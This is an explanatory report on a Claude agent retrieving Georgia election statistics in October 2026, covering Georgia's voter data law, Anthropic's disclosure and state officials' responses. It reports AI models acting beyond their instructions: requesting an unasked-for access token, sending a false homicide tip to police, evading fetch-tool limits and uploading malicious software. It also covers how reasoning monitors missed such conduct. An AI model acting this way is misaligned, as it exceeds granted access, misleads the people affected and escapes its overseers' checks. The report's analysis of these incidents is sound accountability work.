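# Georgia officials' response to a Claude agent's retrieval of state election data, October 2026

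## Georgia's election data and the systems that hold it

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, told the Georgia secretary of state's office that a Claude model had retrieved election data from a state website without anyone asking it to get the data that way. The model had been working on a statistics project inside the company. On 25 October, nine days before the midterm elections, the public learned that Georgia was the state involved. *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (Wickert and Groves, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the model took only aggregate counts, meaning totals for a group or place that name no individual. State officials said the data came from a public web page and that there had been no hack.

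News reports called the material "voter data" or "voting data", terms that cover both a county's turnout total and a voter's Social Security number. Georgia publishes turnout totals for free and keeps Social Security numbers confidential by law, with several kinds of record between those extremes. The seriousness of the retrieval therefore depends first on which kind of record the model took and which computer system held it.

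### Who runs the elections

Georgia divides election administration among a state office, a state board and 159 counties. The secretary of state is the chief election official. Informing Democracy's *Secretary of State*, a guide to the post, lists training county registrars each year among the secretary's duties. The office also keeps the statewide voter list and publishes election statistics. Brad Raffensperger, a Republican, headed the office in October 2026.

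The State Election Board is a separate five-member body. It writes rules to keep election practices uniform across the counties (Georgia State Election Board) and oversees cases of possible election law violations (Georgia Recorder, 2025). It has no direct role in determining results. The secretary of state led the board for most of its 60 years, until the legislature removed Raffensperger as chair in 2021 under pressure over the 2020 election (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The secretary of state's office, which answered for the website in 2026, therefore no longer led the board that handles election law cases.

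County governments register voters and run the polling places. In November 2024 they used 2,658 voting locations and 18,580 poll workers, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), a federal survey. Georgia had 7,174,961 active registered voters, and about 5.3 million people voted, 71% of them early and in person. The 2026 midterms on 3 November included the election for Raffensperger's successor (Ballotpedia, *Georgia Secretary of State election, 2026*). If voters followed the same pattern as in 2024, many had already voted when the news about Claude broke.

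### From vote counts to Social Security numbers

The least sensitive data is the vote total for each candidate or question. The Georgia Secretary of State's office posts current and past results on its website, where anyone can read them for free. The menu of the office's *Election Data Hub* page lists results separately from registration statistics, voter history files and voter lists.

Registration and turnout counts describe people rather than ballots. They include, for example, the number of people on the rolls in one precinct or the number of women in a county who voted early. These counts are also free. Cobb County, in the Atlanta suburbs, posts a count of its active voters by precinct and updates it monthly, and its older reports split registrations by age group and district. A precinct turnout of 400 means only that 400 people took part. It doesn't show whom they chose, though turnout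 counts are easily mistaken for vote counts.

Georgia's voter list has one row per registered person, including the person's name. Section 21-2-225 of the Georgia code, reproduced in Justia's *GA Code § 21-2-225* (2024), lets anyone inspect the secretary of state's data on registered voters, with a few exceptions. The secretary must supply copies and sets the price. Buyers may not use the data for commercial purposes, and the Georgia Secretary of State's *Voter List Order Form* (2022) warns that doing so is a misdemeanour.

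A statewide voter list costs $485, a list for one county $70, and a list for up to five precincts in a county $35, according to the July 2024 price schedule in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Order Voter Registration Lists and Files*. Based on 2024 registration figures, the statewide list covers about 7 million active voters. The office emails the file about two weeks after the order.

The file has just over fifty fields, including the voter's name, registration number, home and mailing addresses, year of birth, race, gender, registration date, voting districts and the date the person last voted. The "Last Party Voted" field gives the party whose ballot the voter last took in a primary, but no field gives party membership.

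The voter list's only record of participation is the date each person last voted. Voter history files record whether someone voted in a particular election and by what method. A related absentee file shows when a voter applied for a ballot, when the ballot went out and whether officials rejected it. None of the three files shows whom anyone voted for. The office posts the history and absentee files on its website. In *A Deep Dive Into Voting Numbers*, a 2020 Georgia Public Broadcasting episode, the analyst Ryan Anderson described combining these files with a purchased voter list, then priced at about $250, to run GeorgiaVotes.com, which publishes early-voting totals by demographic group and district.

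A file's price is a poor guide to its sensitivity. The absentee file, which records named people's steps in voting by mail, was free to download in 2020, while the voter list cost money. Anyone who pays the fee can get the voter list.

The confidential fields, which cannot be bought, are the month and day of a voter's birth, Social Security and driver's licence numbers, email address, and the place where the person applied to register. Bank statements that voters submit as identification are also confidential, and the public may see an original registration form only if a court orders it. Under Georgia Statutes § 21-2-225.1, residents of family violence shelters and voters with certain protective orders can also ask their county to hide their home address.

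Section 21-2-225 lets Georgia share voters' birth dates, Social Security numbers and licence numbers with another state or federal agency if that agency has authority to hold them, uses them only to identify the voter in its own database and keeps them confidential.

### The Data Hub

Officials named the Data Hub, a free set of interactive pages on the secretary of state's website, as the public source of the data that Claude retrieved. The main page covers registration. Other pages cover turnout, with separate graphics for absentee, early and total turnout, as on the December 2022 runoff page of the Georgia Secretary of State's *Data Hub*. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Election Data Hub* described turnout and demographic figures for each county.

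The office added a filter to the hub's turnout map about six months before news of the retrieval broke. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Secretary Raffensperger Unveils New Voter Data Tool to Enhance Election Transparency* (2026), a press release of 29 April, announced that visitors could filter the map by Republican, Democratic or non-partisan ballot. They could also see turnout by race and gender, according to WUGA's *Secretary of State Raffensperger announces new voter tracking feature* (2026). Both described the filter as showing party affiliation, but it sorts by the ballot a person selected.

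The hub's absentee and turnout graphics summarize the absentee and voter history files that the office also posts for download. Counties finish uploading "voter credit", the record that a person took part, in the days after an election. The same total can therefore be read free on a chart or computed from a file of individual records. Anthropic's spokesperson told Wickert and Groves that the counts Claude took could be derived from data the state sells. This is compatible with the officials' statement that the data was free on the hub, but the two sources don't offer the same counts. Someone who buys the voter list can count voters by any combination of its fields, such as birth year within a fire district, while a visitor to the hub gets only the breakdowns that the office chose to build.

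WSB-TV's *AI bot accessed public voter data through Georgia data hub, state says* (2026) described the hub as a place where people and systems can get information. By that description, a program reading the hub is not unusual in itself.

### Ten voters turned into counts

This example shows how a voter list becomes a set of counts. It uses ten invented people and two real Georgia counties, Cobb (large) and Echols (small).

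| Registration number | Name | County | Year of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | Adams | Cobb | 2001 |
| 002 | Baker | Cobb | 1998 |
| 003 | Cole | Cobb | 1985 |
| 004 | Diaz | Cobb | 1979 |
| 005 | Evans | Cobb | 1968 |
| 006 | Ford | Cobb | 1955 |
| 007 | Green | Cobb | 1949 |
| 008 | Hill | Echols | 1990 |
| 009 | Irwin | Echols | 1972 |
| 010 | Jones | Echols | 1944 |

The public list has only the year of birth, so the age groups below go by the age each voter reaches during 2026.

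| County | 18–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Echols | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Anyone with the first table can make the second by sorting and counting. Recreating the first table from the second is not normally possible, because counting discards the names and many different lists would give the same totals. Suppose someone had the second table and knew the ten names, but not where the people lived or how old they were. The counts would allow 10! / (2! × 3! × 2! × 2! × 1!) = 75,600 ways to assign the ten people to the groups, and there would be even more possibilities if the names were unknown.

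The exception is a group with one member. Only one voter in the Echols row is 65 or over, so a neighbour who knows that Jones fits that description can pick Jones out of the table. The neighbour learns nothing new from this, but if the table also showed which party's primary ballot each group took, it would reveal Jones's choice. Larger groups can have the same problem when every member made the same choice. If both Echols voters aged 30 to 64 took Democratic ballots, the table would reveal that about each of them. Statistical agencies often merge or suppress small groups for this reason.

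For most of Georgia's counts, this exception does little extra harm, since a list of the county's voters, sold for $70, already gives each person's name, year of birth and last party ballot. It would matter more for counts built from confidential fields, and it could also matter for vote counts. If Jones were the only person in a precinct to vote by mail, and the county published results by precinct and method, the precinct's mail result would show how Jones voted, which no voter file contains.

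### The website, the registration system and the voting machines

The Data Hub is part of the public website, where the office publishes information for people to read. Officials create and change voter registrations in a different system, the Georgia Registered Voter Information System (GARViS), which includes the confidential fields. Raffensperger and the technology companies that helped build GARViS announced its launch in March 2023, according to AllOnGeorgia's *Secretary of State Announces Launch of Georgia Registered Voter Information System*.

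An intruder in the registration system could copy Social Security numbers with read access, or cancel registrations with write access, leaving voters to dispute the cancellations with poll workers on election day. Copying totals from a statistics page doesn't enable a person to do either of these things.

Some public web pages, however, lead to changes in the registration system. Georgians can register online, and online registrations made up 14.7% of the registration transactions in the 2024 federal survey. Voters who leave the state can cancel their registration through a form on the secretary of state's website. "It was only the website" would be a weak reassurance if an incident involved one of those forms, but the Data Hub is a page for viewing statistics.

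The machines that record and tally votes are a third, offline system. The website shows the results that those machines and county officials counted. Changing a number on the website could mislead the public for a while, but it would not change the ballots or the tally.

### Where Georgia draws the line

The secretary of state's office had spent much of the previous year in a dispute over which parts of a voter's record are public. In August 2025 the US Justice Department asked Georgia for information about its compliance with the National Voter Registration Act, which covers, among other things, how states maintain their voter rolls. On 8 December, the Georgia Secretary of State (2025) replied with the complete list of registered voters, including the date each person last voted, and directed the department to the voter history files and the Data Hub for more. The office withheld full birth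 dates, Social Security numbers and driver's licence numbers. Its general counsel, Charlene McGowan, argued that the exception for government agencies did not apply because the department had not given identifying voters in its own database as the reason for its request.

The department sued Raffensperger that month. According to Courthouse News, it wanted names, birth dates, addresses, licence numbers and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. But the Georgia Secretary of State's office said in a 13 January statement, *Secretary Raffensperger Continues Fight to Keep Georgians’ Social Security Numbers from Unknown* (2026), that the department had requested full Social Security numbers and intended to share the data with an unnamed third party. The number of digits probably made little difference to the state's position, because the office's order form for voter lists already ruled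 out supplying even part of a Social Security number.

Some state senators introduced a resolution calling on the office to release the data. Raffensperger (2026), then running for governor, replied in an opinion article for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the legislature was demanding something its own laws prohibited. He also gave a practical reason for refusing, writing that scammers most want a Social Security number, a licence number and a birth date together.

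The federal government argued that it needed the data to check whether states were maintaining their rolls as federal law requires. A judge in Macon dismissed the case in January because the department had filed it in the wrong court. The department filed again on 23 January, according to Bodinson's *United States of America v. Raffensperger*. Judge Victoria Marie Calvert dismissed the second case on 30 September 2026. Calvert found that federal law does not override Georgia's voter privacy law, and that neither the National Voter Registration Act nor the Help America Vote Act requires the state to disclose the sensitive fields, according to *Judge tosses Trump administration lawsuit seeking Georgia voter data* (Groves, 2026). Georgia could satisfy federal law with a redacted list, according to WSB-TV's *Federal judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit seeking Georgia’s unredacted voter records* (2026).

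Groves reported that more than a dozen states had handed over their voter rolls or committed to doing so, although by then the administration had lost more than two dozen of the 30 cases it had brought against states that refused.

Georgia treats part of each voter's record as public and part as confidential. The state will sell anyone a voter's name, home address, race and year of birth, but it went to court to avoid giving the federal government voters' full dates of birth. Aggregate counts are clearly public. When the office described the data Claude retrieved as public in late October, less than four weeks after the ruling, it relied on a distinction it had been defending since the previous December. That distinction concerns who may have the data and doesn't settle how a program may retrieve it.

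### Agent, access token and paywall

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening web pages and sending requests, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. A person sets the goal and the model chooses many of the steps, so it can get the right information in a way that nobody asked it to.

An access token is a string of characters that a website issues to a visitor or program and accepts as permission to query its data. Some sites give one automatically to every visitor's browser so that a chart can load its figures, and others issue one only after the visitor logs in or pays. A working token shows that the site's software will answer a query, but it is weaker evidence that the site's owner meant to allow the query.

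Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported that Claude got around a paywall, in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*. Georgia charges for the voter list but not for the Data Hub, and it is disputed whether the counts were behind a paywall.

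## What Claude did, and what Anthropic reported on 9 October

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers actions Claude models took while staff were testing them or using them for work. One of its cases is very probably the Georgia retrieval, but Anthropic named neither the state nor the agency. The public learned that Georgia was involved sixteen days later.

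Anthropic did not name any of the organizations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also withheld some details of each case. It did disclose that some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States, and that it had notified those agencies and briefed the White House.

### Four kinds of unintended action

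Anthropic grouped the cases by what Claude had done:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It sent off a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got past a restriction on data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one, to evade limits in its fetch tool, the program through which it downloads web pages.

These actions vary considerably in seriousness. A limit in the fetch tool restricts Claude, so evading it doesn't necessarily affect anyone outside the company. Running commands on another organization's server is close to what most people mean by hacking. The Georgia retrieval fits the group of actions involving tokens and fees.

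A model can go wrong even on a task that sounds harmless. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, but the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

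A longer list of prohibitions would have prevented this tip, but nobody can list every bad step in advance for pages chosen at random. The statistics project had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when a person set a reasonable task and the model took a step the person had not asked for.

### The statistics project

The case that Wickert and Groves connected with Georgia began when a researcher used Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project that needed public data from an agency's website. Anthropic did not name the agency. An Anthropic spokesperson later gave Curi and Isenstadt a similar account of the Georgia retrieval, saying it was part of an internal project to pull public data.

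Claude's assignment was therefore to collect public data. Wickert and Groves also reported that Claude accessed the data without being prompted. This means that nobody had asked it to get the data the way it did, not that the model took an interest in Georgia's elections by itself.

Claude came to a dashboard, an interactive page of figures, that held information normally available for a fee, according to the spokesperson. Claude needed an access token to query the dashboard. It requested one without being asked to, and the site granted the request. According to the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), an old version of the agency's website issued tokens to visitors, which Anthropic regarded as a loophole.

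By this account, Claude got access by requesting it from a website, without guessing a password or using someone else's credentials. That is less serious than a break-in, though an old version of a site may still issue access tokens only because nobody has switched it off. Whether there was a fee barrier is disputed.

The dashboard returned aggregate counts. The spokesperson said Claude did not enter the voter registration system, change any voting records or pull any individual voter's record.

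The spokesperson told Wickert and Groves that anyone could derive the counts from the voter data Georgia sells. Those files don't record whom anyone voted for, so if the spokesperson was right, the counts were probably of voters, such as registration or turnout figures. Curi and Isenstadt called the data "aggregate vote counts", which suggests totals for candidates instead.

### How firmly the report is tied to Georgia

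Anthropic has confirmed that Claude retrieved Georgia's data, so that fact does not depend on the October report. The link between the report and the Georgia incident is an inference. Wickert and Groves wrote only that Anthropic "appeared to reference" the incident.

The two accounts very likely describe the same project, though they could describe two separate ones. Both involve an agency's website and a statistics project inside Anthropic that needed public data. The spokesperson's remark about a token and a fee also closely matches one of the report's four categories.

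The model's identity is less certain. In the statements about Georgia that reporters quoted, the spokesperson said "Claude" or "the model" without giving a version. The name Mythos 5 comes from the October report, so it applies to the Georgia retrieval only if that report describes the same incident.

### What is not public

Wickert and Groves reported that state officials had not said when the retrieval happened. If the model involved was Mythos 5, which came out in June, the retrieval probably took place between June and early October, though it could have been somewhat earlier because a company's staff can use a model before its release. Without the date, outsiders cannot work out how long Anthropic took to notice the retrieval or to tell the state, and delay was the Philadelphia police's main complaint about the false tip.

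The number of queries and the exact tables are not public. The tables matter more, because one query can return a single statewide total or thousands of totals for small groups. A table that split Georgia's 7,174,961 active voters in 2024 by county (159), sex (two groups) and age (five groups) would have 1,590 groups, averaging about 4,500 voters. Splitting the same voters by the state's 2,658 voting locations instead of by county would give 26,580 groups averaging about 270 voters, and some would be far smaller. Both tables would count as aggregate data, but the second would come much closer to describing individuals.

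Because the state already sells the voter list, the exact tables would mainly help outsiders check Anthropic's description of the data.

### Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 is one of two configurations of the same model. The other, Claude Fable 5, is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it to only a small number of trusted partners.

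The missing safeguards may have had little to do with the token request. They are meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous work such as hacking, and a request for a token that a site gives its visitors can look like ordinary browsing. Fable 5 might well have requested the token too.

There is better evidence that Mythos 5 generally tended to push past boundaries. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic tested several models on a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as an outlier on tests of related behaviours, such as willingness to probe boundaries.

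The assessment identified two faults in the models it examined, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and a reckless model keeps trying to finish its task even when this could cause harm. Mild recklessness would fit Claude's conduct in the statistics project, since it continued where a careful assistant might have stopped to ask the researcher. This is a guess, because the spokesperson described Claude's actions but not its reasoning. Claude may have treated the token as a routine part of loading the page.

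In September Anthropic also wrote that the faults Claude showed in its hacking tests were unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Georgia retrieval happened during ordinary use, a statistics project, but it doesn't refute the claim, because requesting a token is far less serious than anything in those tests. It does show that a model can work around a restriction when nobody has told it to attack anything, which testing only on hacking exercises would miss.

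### Why Anthropic ranked the case lower

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and on 9 September it disclosed a fourth. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

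The differences between that incident and the statistics project are large:

| | Cybersecurity test | Statistics project |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a secret on a fictional target's machine | Pull public data from an agency's website |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Needed for the task |
| What Mythos 5 did | Published malicious software and used leaked credentials | Requested an access token |
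| Result | 15 systems installed the software, and the model entered a security vendor's database | The dashboard returned aggregate counts |

Anthropic called the October cases significantly less severe than these incidents in terms of both alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and security. It also judged that the cases it had found so far had had minimal real-world impact. Both judgements cover all four categories together, so neither is specific to Georgia.

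They are still reasonable judgements about Georgia. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the retrieval exposed no confidential fields and altered nothing, and the state could have lost at most a fee.

Severity and impact can differ, though. The false tip in Philadelphia had little effect because it ended up as spam, and a more convincing one might have taken up a detective's time. The low impact in Georgia likewise depended partly on what the dashboard held. A model that requests whatever token it needs could do more damage on a site where a token opens confidential records. It might also behave more carefully there, but the Georgia retrieval is not evidence either way.

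Anthropic has revised an earlier assessment, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Less than six weeks later, after a fuller analysis, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and judged the models' conduct more harshly, though the facts of the attacks had not changed. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

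Anthropic's first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote), missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found no other case as severe as the four. The wider search makes the ranking more credible, but Anthropic did the ranking itself. It signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, but that investigation concerns the four cybersecurity incidents.

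### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's most drastic change was to turn off live internet access for all internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reported that the restriction would last until Anthropic confirmed that its monitoring reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Southern (2026) also reported the restriction in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

This would have prevented the false tip in Philadelphia, which a model sent during an automated test on live web pages. It might not have prevented the Georgia retrieval, which the spokesperson described as internal use for a statistics project. A researcher who needs data from a website cannot collect it offline.

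An earlier safeguard has a similar gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious, that monitors models in real time. It looks for a model that aggressively probes or escapes its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets onto the internet. When it detects such an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But a model collecting public data from a website is supposed to be online, and a single request for a token hardly counts as aggressive probing.

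Anthropic also tested after-the-fact monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. The live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviours in the cybersecurity incidents.

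The spokesperson told Curi and Isenstadt that Anthropic had since put in place mitigations "to block these kinds of actions". This change matters most for Georgia, but the published statement did not describe the mitigations. Such a block is hard to design. A rule against all token requests would stop a model from reading the many pages that issue tokens automatically. A narrower rule would have to distinguish these tokens from ones the site's owner reserves for paying customers, but the technical exchange may look the same in both cases if the site issues tokens to any visitor.

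## Who was told between 8 and 25 October

Anthropic first contacted the Georgia secretary of state's office about the retrieval on 8 October, a day before publishing its report, and the White House alerted the office on 9 October. The office gave both dates, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia Secretary of State says AI bot had no access to sensitive voter information* (2026). The public found out on the evening of Sunday 25 October, 17 days after Anthropic first contacted the office. *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026), which Fox Business created at 5:32 pm, was among the first reports, and Axios followed at 6:26 pm.

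Early voting began on 12 or 13 October. Georgia law sets the start for the fourth Monday before an election, which in 2026 was the Columbus Day holiday. The office learned of the retrieval four or five days before voting started, and the public learned of it almost two weeks into voting.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late September | Anthropic discovers incidents involving government and other systems |
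| 8 October | Anthropic contacts the secretary of state's office and, about a different incident, the US State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic contacts the White House's AI task force and publishes its report; the White House contacts the secretary of state's office |
| 12 or 13 October | Early voting begins in Georgia |
| 25 October | News reports name Georgia |
| 3 November | Election day |

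The late September date comes from a task force statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) print in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. If the Georgia retrieval was one of the incidents that Anthropic discovered then, the company took between one and two and a half weeks to tell the state. According to the statement, Anthropic briefed the task force on 9 October, so when the White House alerted Georgia, it was probably passing on what the company had just told it.

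### What the office found

The office investigated and concluded that Claude had no access to sensitive voter information such as Social Security numbers. Anthropic later investigated and reached the same conclusion, WSB-TV reported. "We did our due diligence," Raffensperger said on 26 October.

Andy Green, who teaches cybersecurity at Kennesaw State University in Georgia, also looked at the Data Hub and the website and saw no sign that sensitive information was accessible. His review is useful outside support, but he could see only what the site exposed to visitors. Establishing what Claude took requires a record of its queries, which the state or Anthropic would have to supply.

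The investigation can explain the 17 days only up to the date it ended. Finding out what a statistics dashboard can return probably takes a few days. If the office had its answer by the middle of October, it knew for most of the period that nothing sensitive had got out.

### The White House directive

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with three other officials. The administration calls it the Super Intelligence Force. On 9 October the task force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It told Anthropic to expect to provide "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public".

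The federal incident that drew the most attention involved the State Department. An Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems.

*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) noted on 10 October that the task force had called the duty to report "not optional" but had not said what would happen to a company that failed to comply. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. At the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).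 They assigned one official, Emil Michael, to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems.

The directive applied to companies, so it did not require the Georgia secretary of state's office to announce anything. Anthropic complied only in part, because a Georgia voter reading its report could not tell that it concerned Georgia. Only some of the affected organizations had asked to stay unnamed, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and it is unclear whether the office was one of them.

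Georgia's office, like any other agency, could still identify itself. By the evening of 9 October, a State Department official had described the visa applications to reporters, and Philadelphia police had spoken publicly about the false homicide tip.

### Did the administration press Georgia to speak?

Curi and Isenstadt reported on 25 October that administration officials had urged the secretary of state's office to disclose the retrieval sooner and that the office had not heeded the requests. They attributed this to one unnamed source familiar with the matter. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. Officials Urged Georgia to Disclose Claude Data Query Sooner, Axios Reports* (2026) repeated the claim but credited it to Axios, so they don't add a second source.

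The claim is plausible. The office says the White House contacted it on 9 October, the same day the task force publicly demanded transparency from Anthropic. It would have been natural for officials to want the same from Georgia.

There are also reasons for caution. The administration had been suing Raffensperger for confidential voter data and had lost in court on 30 September, so someone sympathetic to it might have been glad to make his office look secretive. "Urged" could describe anything from a remark on the phone to a formal request. The White House also knew about the retrieval by 9 October and could have told the public itself. It stayed silent too, though it may have left the decision to the state out of deference.

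In the comments of 26 October that WSB-TV and Tech Times UK quoted, Raffensperger talked about what Claude had reached. He called it reckless to treat access to public information as a hack, which implies that there was little to disclose. He did not say in those comments when the office should have told voters, or whether anyone had pressed it to do so.

### Georgia's breach notification law

Two Georgia laws might have required the office to tell someone. The first, Georgia Statutes' *Notification required upon breach of security regarding personal information* (2026), section 10-1-912, requires an organization that holds personal information to notify people when an unauthorized person acquires it. The organization must do so as quickly as possible, allowing for the needs of law enforcement and the time it takes to determine the extent of the breach.

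The law covers most state agencies, and very likely the secretary of state's office. But it defines personal information narrowly. Under the Georgia Code's *Definitions* (2021), section 10-1-911, the term means a person's name together with one of these:

- a Social Security number
- a driver's licence or state identification number
- a usable financial account or card number
- a password or other access code.

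Any of these items can also count without a name if it would be enough for identity theft. Information that the government lawfully makes available to the public does not count.

Aggregate counts contain none of these, so on the reported facts the office had no duty to notify anyone under this law. The definition is so narrow that the answer would have been the same if Claude had taken the entire voter list. It would even have been the same for some data that Georgia's election law keeps confidential:

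| Data taken | Confidential under election law? | Notice required under the breach law? |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout totals for a county | No | No |
| Names, home addresses and years of birth | No | No |
| Names and full dates of birth | Yes | No |
| Names and unencrypted Social Security numbers | Yes | Yes |

The lack of a legal duty to notify is therefore weak evidence that an incident was harmless. The description of the data is better evidence in this case.

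If Claude had got into the voter registration system and copied Social Security numbers, Georgia's data breach law would have required the office to notify every affected resident. For a breach affecting more than 100,000 people, an agency may instead notify by email those whose addresses it has, post a conspicuous notice on its website and inform major statewide media. A breach of the full voter roll would have become public that way. The law does not require notice to a regulator, according to *Georgia Data Breach Notification Statute*, a summary by the law firm Constangy.

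### The duty to report cyber incidents

The second law, the Georgia Code's *Sharing and Reporting of Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2022), section 38-3-22.2, requires state agencies to report certain cyber attacks, data breaches and uses of malware to the director of emergency management and homeland security. The duty applies to types of incident that the director has determined would endanger lives, substantially affect the security of data and information systems, or affect critical systems or services.

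Reading totals from a statistics page doesn't seem to meet that standard. The office's spokesperson, Robert Sinners, told Wickert and Groves that there had been no breach, hack or harmful tampering. If he is right, the office probably had no duty to report. This is less certain than the conclusion about the breach law, because the section does not define a cyber attack and leaves part of the test to the director.

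The Georgia Technology Authority, the state's own technology agency, also reads the law more broadly. In a presentation, it summarizes the law as a duty to report "any cyber incident on an agency". On its guidance page *In Cybersecurity Incidents*, it tells state bodies to report within an hour of recognizing a problem. An hour is too short for a full investigation, so an agency following this advice would report before establishing how serious the problem was. A cautious official might well have filed a report on 8 October, even if it later proved unnecessary.

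Under a separate rule, an agency that reports an incident to the federal government can meet its state duty by giving the director substantially the same information within two hours. The White House's contact with Georgia on 9 October would not have triggered this rule, since the information went from the federal government to the state.

The same section exempts these reports from public inspection, so the office could have followed the broadest reading of the law and the public would still have learned nothing until 25 October.

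### Should the office have told voters earlier?

Neither law required a public announcement, so officials had to judge whether to make one. An earlier announcement would probably not have changed how anyone voted or protected anyone's data. Its main benefit would have been greater trust in the office. When the news came from reporters, along with a claim that the office had ignored requests to speak, officials had to explain both what had happened and why they had kept quiet. People who already distrusted Georgia's elections could take the silence as a sign that officials had something to hide.

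If the office had published a short notice on 14 October, experts and journalists would also have had 20 days to investigate before election day, instead of nine. Green examined the site within about a day of the first reports.

A possible weakness in the website was a good reason for the office to stay silent for a few days and to leave out technical details, but it doesn't justify saying nothing for 17 days. The old version of the site that, by the Guardian's account, issued tokens to visitors may have been such a weakness, and publicity might have led other people to try the same thing before the state could fix it. But the office could have announced the retrieval without describing the method, much as Anthropic did on 9 October. Sinners also said that the office had "zero reason" to change its website, and if that is right, there was no weakness to keep secret.

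The better argument for waiting is that an announcement could have caused alarm over very little. Websites receive automated visits all the time, and if an election office announced each harmless one, people would soon ignore its warnings. The coverage after 25 October shows the risk was real. Raw Story reported the retrieval of aggregate counts under the headline *Horror as rogue AI smashes through paywall to grab voter data* (2026). A similar headline on the first day of early voting might have worried some people about casting a ballot.

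Unlike a routine automated visit, this retrieval was already known outside the office. An AI company had reported it to the state, the White House had followed up, and Anthropic had published a report that mentioned unnamed state agencies, so the story was likely to come out before the election. Silence could delay the alarm but probably not prevent it, and the delay moved the news closer to election day. Once the office was satisfied that Claude had taken only public totals, a brief statement saying so would have been safer.

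## What officials said on 25 and 26 October

Jordan Fuchs, Georgia's deputy secretary of state, gave the first public statement, which WSB-TV published at 4:12 pm on Sunday 25 October. "This was publicly available data accessed through our data hub," Fuchs said, adding that the bot had not got into the voter registration system. State officials also said the bot had not accessed a voter file, but they did not specify which data it had accessed.

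Compton repeated the denials for Fox Business. At 6:26 pm, Axios published an account very different from WSB-TV's. WSB-TV had described a bot reading a public source of data and had not mentioned a paywall or the notice that Anthropic gave the state on 8 October. Curi and Isenstadt wrote in Axios that Claude had bypassed a paywall, attributing this to both Georgia officials and Anthropic. It is unclear whether Fuchs was answering a reporter's question or the office wanted to release its own account first.

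"Publicly available" could describe many kinds of data, including a copy of the entire voter list, because Georgia sells its voters' names and home addresses to anyone who pays. On Sunday afternoon, only the denial about a voter file ruled out that the data was such a copy.

### Raffensperger on audits

On Monday morning, as the final week of early voting began, Raffensperger spoke mostly about why voters could trust the results rather than about the data retrieval. 95.5 WSB's *Georgia election officials confirm AI bot accessed public voting data* (2026), first posted at 7:53 am, quoted him crediting photo ID, citizenship checks and fast counting. He also cited a state audit that had found the voter list 99.9% accurate. If the remaining 0.1% were all errors, that would be about 7,200 of the state's active voters in 2024.

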